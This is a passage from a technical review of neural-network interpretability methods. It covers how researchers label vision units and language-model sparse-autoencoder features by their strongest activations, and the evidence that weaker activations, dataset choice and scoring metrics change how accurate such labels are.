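Oikarinen and Weng tried to describe the whole range with one formula instead of five, writing a unit's activation as a weighted sum of the probabilities that an image contains certain concepts. For unit 136, the largest weights include 2.78 for snowmobile, 2.60 for ski and 1.97 for sled. They fitted the weights on some images and tested the predictions on others. For the last stage of ResNet-50, the predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for labels from CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN's. Squaring these correlations gives about 14%, 3.5% and 1% of the variance explained.

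A better prediction of a unit's activation may not preserve the unit's effect on the network, so the researchers tested this by replacing the real activation with the predicted one. A score of 1 means the network's loss on each image stays the same, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always using the unit's average activation. The best version of the weighted sum scored 0.07, and the earlier methods scored about 0.02 or less. Describing the whole range of activations therefore improves on describing the peak, but on this test both miss nearly all of a unit's effect. The researchers suspect that many units have no short description.

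### A bias that the strongest images do not reveal

Weaker activations can also reveal useful information. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In the training images, squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could learn to use position as a shortcut. In the case they describe most fully, position indicated the shape in about 60% of the images.

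They then ranked the images by the activation of the output unit for "square". The top six were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. Of six images drawn at random from around zero activation, three were ovals or hearts on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. Being on the left had raised the activation for ovals and hearts to the same level as for squares elsewhere.

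The result makes sense for the same reason that a neuron discriminates best on the flank of its tuning curve. A large, clear square scores high wherever it is, so position makes little visible difference among the highest-scoring images. Near zero, the evidence from shape is nearly balanced, so even a small effect of position is visible. Accuracy would not have revealed the shortcut either, since at this strength of bias the network did better than an unbiased one on a fair test set. Six images are a small sample, but O'Mahony and colleagues had planted the bias themselves and confirmed by another method that the network's last hidden layer encodes position. They also used mid-range images to retrain networks on photographs of faces and birds, and report that this made the networks less dependent on shortcuts.

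### Synthesised images

Activation maximisation can produce an image that drives a unit far above its response to any natural image. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that such an image can be completely unrelated to how the unit responds to natural images.

They did this by building a small circuit into a trained network. Let *F* be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and *D* that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. Add a detector *E*, trained to output 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthesised one, and a large constant *k*. The circuit can then compute

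B = max(0, D − kE),

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

A = B + C.

For a natural image, *E* is 1, so *B* is zero and *A* equals *F*. During activation maximisation, *E* is 0, so *C* is zero and *A* equals *D*. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but the image synthesised for it shows a doughnut. The detector can easily tell the two kinds of image apart because the search starts from random noise, and it was right 99.5% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

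In another network, researchers added filters that stay silent for natural images and become active only at the extreme activation levels that synthesised images produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical synthesised images, but the network's accuracy did not change. These units are an extreme case of cells that share a preferred stimulus but have different functions.

Someone has to build such circuits on purpose, so they show only what is possible. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary networks. If a synthesised "cat" image shows what a cat unit responds to, it should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. The researchers used the similarity between two photographs of the same class as the highest score a synthesised image could be expected to reach. They report that synthesised and natural images largely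 take different paths through the network.

That is a good reason to doubt that a synthesised optimum explains how a network handles photographs. It does not apply to top-activating examples, which are natural images and follow natural paths. Walker's experiment on mice is also different, because it tested whether the synthesised image drives the living neuron strongly, and the image did. The experiment did not compare the paths by which the synthesised and natural images reached the neuron.

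### What people can predict from the strongest images

The best evidence for top-activating examples comes from studies in which people use them. Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants images that strongly activate a unit and asked which of two new images would activate it more. Participants did well with natural examples, and better than with the then state-of-the-art synthesised ones. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues ran further studies of human understanding in 2021 and 2023. Geirhos and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, cite this work as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of synthesised images.

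Seeing the images that activate a unit most strongly tells a person something real about its selectivity. Other people's ability to recognise the same pattern in new images is a check that the researcher did not imagine it. But the strongest images help with only part of the unit's activation range. According to Oikarinen and Weng, Zimmermann's 2023 study found that people can often understand a unit's very highest activations but quickly struggle when more of the range is included. This fits what La Rosa's group found with an automatic search.

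Participants in the human studies predict a unit's activation (its selectivity), whereas Top Impact measures the change in the network's answers (the unit's effect). People could perfectly predict a unit's strongest activations even if 90% of its effect came from weaker ones.

### Newer vision models

Oikarinen and Weng's Top Impact figures are all for ResNet-50, a 2015 convolutional network, and vision transformers might give different ones. When the researchers scored their descriptions on a transformer, they found some units whose activations matched a short description with a correlation above 0.9, which they had not seen in convolutional networks. If such a unit barely activates for anything except its one concept, its strongest images could account for most of its effect. The same layer also contained dead units and units that were hard to describe, so an average over the layer could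 hide any difference from ResNet-50.

Researchers still present units by their strongest activations. *NeuronEye*, a 2026 method for models that answer questions about images, illustrates each unit with the patches that activate it most and masks the rest of the image. It also increases the activity of groups of units relevant to a question. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) crops each image to the region where a unit is most active. It then tests the groups of units it has found by ablating them in three transformers and measuring the loss of accuracy. This establishes that a group has an effect, but it doesn't separate the effect of strong activations from that of weak ones.

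*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) goes further by using a written explanation of a unit to predict its activation for every part of an input. The predictions match the real activations in the examples it displays, including one of a unit that is active for the first word of each sentence, but these examples are again a selected sample.

The closest recent test of activation ranges comes from language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment on steering, which changes a model's activations to push its output towards or away from a concept. Changing a unit only when its activation fell within the range associated with the concept controlled the output about as well as changing it every time, and did much less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. This would be expected if the same unit has other functions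 at other activation levels.

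## Describing language-model features by the text that activates them most

Language models have too many units for people to label by hand, so researchers have a second language model label them. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each unit has an activation on each token. A program collects the passages on which a unit is most active, and the second model writes a short description of what they have in common. Describing a unit this way relies on the same inference a physiologist makes when naming a V1 cell after the bar it responds to most strongly.

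### How a model writes and scores a label

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. For each neuron:

1. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated the neuron, with its activation on each token, and asked for a short description.
2. They gave the description alone to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test passages. This step is called simulation.
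3. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so each neuron was tested on only ten passages, five containing its top activations and five drawn at random ("top-and-random" sampling). About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored 0.8 or more.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed scores that take less compute and require a model to answer only yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model uses a label to predict whether each passage contains something that activates the unit. In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marks fit the label. Random guessing is right half the time on either test.

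### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them. Much recent work therefore labels the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations at one point in a model as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and the feature's activation on a token is the amount of that direction in the sum.

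If **x** is the list of the model's activations on a token, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where *b* is a constant, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ(x) is its activation, which cannot be negative. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, with the penalty proportional to the sum of *f*ᵢ(x)|*d*ᵢ|.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The remaining features were each active, on average, on about one token in 39,000.

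Features are easier to label than neurons. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on the model Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for features and 0.62 for neurons, even when they counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token.

### The same neuron in different datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether the text that activates a neuron most suggests the same label when it comes from a different source. They ran 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

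The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer followed patterns that differed between datasets. Among the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described events and began with a date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found the neuron easy to label and had no reason to doubt the pattern.

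Two annotators then examined the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, mixed with sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which sets were which. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons but only 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

The most damaging result was that annotators found a pattern in the top-activating sentences for 82% of 33 random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons in the layer. There is no reason to think a random mixture represents anything, so a pattern in a unit's top sentences is weak evidence that the unit represents something.

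Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to one another, so they look alike whatever the direction represents. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns.

The range of a neuron's ten strongest activations in one dataset overlapped with the corresponding range in another only 38% of the time. In the other cases, one dataset's top examples all activated the neuron less strongly than the other's. Pooling the datasets would give the neuron a single top pattern, but the other patterns would still appear at lower activations.

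Sparse autoencoders have not removed the dependence on data. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled about 250 features in each of two models and measured how far a feature keeps its score when some part of the procedure changes. Their measure is

reliability = σ²(between features) / (σ²(between features) + σ²(within a feature)).

Reliability is close to 1 if the same features always score well and close to 0 if a feature's score in one run doesn't predict its score in the next. When the source of the text changed, the reliability of simulation scores was 0.03 in one model and 0.16 in the other. With a different random sample from the same source, it was still about zero. When the label was reworded, it was 0.86 and 0.93, so the scores do depend on what a label means when the test passages stay the same.

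A feature that scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code may be specific to one of them. That is a less plausible explanation for differences between the Pile and C4, which are both large collections of general web text. Yet the ten best-scoring features on one were hardly ever among the ten best on the other. Average scores over all the features varied much less, so the problem mostly affects researchers who use scores to pick particular features.

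### High-scoring labels that fail

A label can score well in simulation and still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of the 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each label, and searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron.

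On average, the 300 neurons were active on 64% of the words that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the words that activated them fitted their labels. One neuron, labelled "days of the week", responded in a sentence about a Wednesday music class, did not respond to a mention of Thursday, and responded in a sentence about Philadelphia. The simulation score did not help to tell good labels from bad ones in this group, but all the neurons had high scores, so there was little variation to compare.

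Top-and-random sampling can give a perfect score to a label that is too broad. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the label is right about them. It is wrong only about passages that contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains "2001" is about 0.5%, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score.

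Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's answers. They used sentences that the model completes correctly, and swapped activations between them:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the activation of the neurons labelled as responding to years.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
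3. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

If the neurons carry the year, changing their activations should change the model's answer. The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, comparing numbers, choosing a verb's tense and naming capital cities. In most of them, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than chance, but still much worse than neurons chosen by directly measuring which were highly active on the concept's words and barely active on others. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measurement accounted for 80% of the effect.

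Activations can therefore identify the neurons that matter, provided the measurement includes words that should not activate a neuron. The labels had lost that information. GPT-2 XL also spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so the test would be hard to pass even with a perfect label of one neuron.

### A feature for legal citations

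An invented feature shows how much a label's accuracy depends on the way one counts. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 of ten million tokens, at only three strengths:

| Strength | Tokens | Legal citations | Summed activation (legal citations) | Summed squared activation (legal citations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 (1,000) | 10,000 (10,000) |
| 3 | 1,900 | 950 | 5,700 (2,850) | 17,100 (8,550) |
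| 1 | 8,000 | 800 | 8,000 (800) | 8,000 (800) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,850 | 14,700 (4,650) | 35,100 (19,350) |

A researcher who reads the top 20 or even 100 examples will see only legal citations. The label "legal citation" is right for 18.5% of the active tokens, which account for 32% of the summed activation and 55% of the summed squared activation.

Counting tokens suits someone who wants to use the feature as a detector. If a program reports a legal citation whenever the feature is active, 18.5% of its reports will be correct. If it reports one only when the feature's strength is at least 3, that rises to 52.5%, but it misses the 800 citations at strength 1.

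Summed activation is the better guide to the feature's effect on the model. The feature adds its direction scaled by its activation, so ten tokens at activation 1 add as much of that direction in total as one token at activation 10. If later layers respond roughly in proportion, about a third of the feature's total effect occurs on legal citations. Top Impact examined a similar question in ResNet-50 and showed that most of a channel's effect comes from outside the images that activate it most.

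Squared activation measures how much a feature contributes to the reconstruction. Deleting a feature with activation *f* and direction *d* on a token adds *f*²|*d*|² to the squared error, as long as the existing error has no component along *d*. The square also suits measuring how far the distribution of next-token probabilities moves, because the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows with the square of the change when the change is small.

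The simulation score weights strong activations similarly. Suppose the feature is active on every legal citation, and a scorer predicts 1 for each citation and 0 elsewhere. The correlation over all ten million tokens is then 4,650 / √(35,100 × 1,850), or 0.58, so the predictions explain a third of the variance. A label that picked out exactly the 10,000 active tokens, but not how strongly each activates the feature, would explain 62%. If the score used five top tokens and five random ones, the label "legal citation" would almost always score a perfect 1.

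### Why the peak may matter more for sparse features

A V1 cell produces most of its spikes at moderate rates. A sparse feature differs because the autoencoder's training penalises all activity, which pushes the feature's activation to exactly zero wherever it doesn't help the reconstruction. If a feature that is zero on nearly every token represents one specific thing, its strong activations are the clearest instances of that thing, and its weak ones may be doubtful cases or errors by the autoencoder. On this view, the text that activates a feature most is the right basis for its label.

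In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by measuring how a feature's accuracy changed with its activation. They studied a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer model, where a simple rule can check whether each token is Arabic. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5. Because the share rose with activation, Arabic must have accounted for more than 81% of the summed activation.

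Concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge have no such rule, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text around each activation matched the label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations of the bridge feature occurred almost entirely on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to other landmarks and bridges. All four features they rated this way became less specific as activation fell. They suggested several reasons, including that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, that weak activations may mark related ideas, and that the autoencoder may separate features imperfectly. They did not expect very weak activations to mean much.

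These results support the defence for the features studied, but the researchers chose those features because they were easy to interpret. The legal-citation feature is inactive on 99.9% of tokens, yet its label is wrong for most of the tokens that activate it, so rare activation alone does not make a label accurate. Sparsity justifies ignoring the tokens where a feature is inactive, but whether its weak activations can also be ignored depends on how many there are and what they do.

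Newer autoencoders remove some weak activations by design. JumpReLU autoencoders set every activation below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK autoencoders keep only the largest few on each token. If weak activations were only leakage, labels based on the top examples in these autoencoders should also fit the weaker activations that remain well.

### Labels from the whole range

Paulo and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU autoencoders. For each of more than 500 features, they showed the labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short passages. These were either the passages that activated the feature most strongly, a random sample of all active passages, or an equal number from each of several bands between the weakest and strongest activations. They then tested every label on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. For the embedding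 score, a small model ranks passages by their similarity to the label.

| Passages shown to the labelling model | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal number from each band | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The figures are medians. Top-only labels were better at rejecting inactive passages but lost more accuracy in the lower bands, so thresholds had not made the weak activations match the strong ones. The overall loss was small, though, at most four points on a scale where guessing scores about 50, and top-only labels did better on the embedding score. The test also weights each tenth of the active passages equally. In the legal-citation example, this corresponds to counting tokens, the weighting least favourable to a label based on the strongest activations.

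Two of their features show what each method can get wrong. Given the passages that activated one feature most strongly, the labelling model described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given passages from the whole range of activation, it added cushions, zones, "buff" as slang, and Buffy, the television character. The wider label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrow one 0.74. Another feature responded to food, leftovers and eating. The strongest passages made this obvious, and the label scored 0.89. Passages from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.54.

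Sampling across the activation range has since become common. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a pipeline that draws seven passages from each of ten activation bands to test a label by fuzzing. The pipeline sets aside features that respond mainly to position in the text or to a few particular tokens.

### What makes a reliable score

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 ways of scoring a neuron's label. It starts with labels known to be right, then either removes half of the inputs a label covers, making it too narrow, or adds as many random inputs as it already covers, making it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases, but only five of the scores did: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve.

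Most of the other metrics failed because units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on one input in a thousand and its label covers twice as many inputs as it should. The label is still correct for 99.9% of inputs, so its accuracy is barely lower than a perfect label's. Its F1 score is 0.67 and its correlation is 0.71, compared with 1 on both for a perfect label.

Checking only a unit's strongest inputs, as many human evaluations do, never detected labels that were too broad. The label "animal" would get a perfect score for a unit that responds only to pets, because all the unit's top images show animals. Correlation with top-and-random sampling also failed this test. The researchers then took units with known functions, such as the outputs of a classifier, and measured how well each scoring method separated right labels from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation over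 all inputs reached 0.88. With top-and-random sampling it reached 0.66, and the rank-based version, which both Anthropic papers had used, reached 0.34.

Correlation, the best of the 18 metrics, gives extra weight to strong activations, as someone who labels units by their strongest activations would want. It works because it also accounts for inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested for that kind of failure directly by generating new text to fit each label. Eight features with label scores above 0.9 did not respond to any of their generated text, although for three of them the cause may be how the passages began.

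*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) finds that items in the yes-or-no tests contain structural cues that reveal the answer. On 50 features, simple rules that used such cues instead of the label beat Llama 3.1 70B at fuzzing. A good fuzzing score may therefore partly reflect how the researchers built the test.

### Labels from a feature's effect

All of these scores measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead labels features by their effect on the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest and lowest results are those the feature promotes and suppresses most. The other method sets the feature to a high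 activation on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. A labelling model then describes the tokens.

Both the text that activates a feature and the words it makes more likely help explain the feature. For example, one feature activates on text about competition in business and finance, but it makes words about war more likely. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Another feature could have the same top text and promote different words, just as two cells with identical responses can send their spikes to different areas.

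To test how well labels described a feature's effect, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the feature while the model generated text, then asked a judge model which of three sets of text matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Labels based on the text that activates a feature most strongly were generally better at describing what activates it, while labels based on its output were generally better at describing its effect. The gap was 15 to 30 percentage points in some cases but much smaller in others. For one set of Gemma 2 features, output labels passed the test of effect 55% to 57% of the time, against 49% for labels from the strongest text. Labels that combined all the methods did best overall, and on Gemma 2 they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both activation and effect.

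In a sample of 100 features, the researchers judged the labels from top text and from output tokens to be similar for 41% and unrelated for 13%. For the rest, one label was a broader version of the other, or the two described complementary sides of the feature. The sample included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common than these figures suggest. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well a label predicted a feature's activations and how well the feature's effect could be described. One of their features makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

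Output labels can also help find inputs that activate features that never respond to any text in a dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 such "dead" features from the tokens each one promotes or suppresses, and activated 576 of the features. Most of the 576 responded to an artificial prompt consisting of the marker that begins a text followed by one of those tokens. This shows that the features can be active, but not that they do anything when the model reads ordinary prose.

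Amplifying a feature shows what it does at high strength. To find out what its weak activations do, one would have to switch the feature off only on the tokens where it is weak and measure how the model's predictions change. The steering experiment in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* comes closest to this test, because it changed activations only within a chosen range, but it used ordinary neurons, not sparse features. For the legal-citation feature, the share of the effect that comes from weak activations depends on how effect grows with activation. If it grows in proportion, the 8,000 weakest tokens account for 54% of the feature's total effect and the 100 strongest for 7%. If it grows with the square, the weakest account for 23% and the strongest for 28%.
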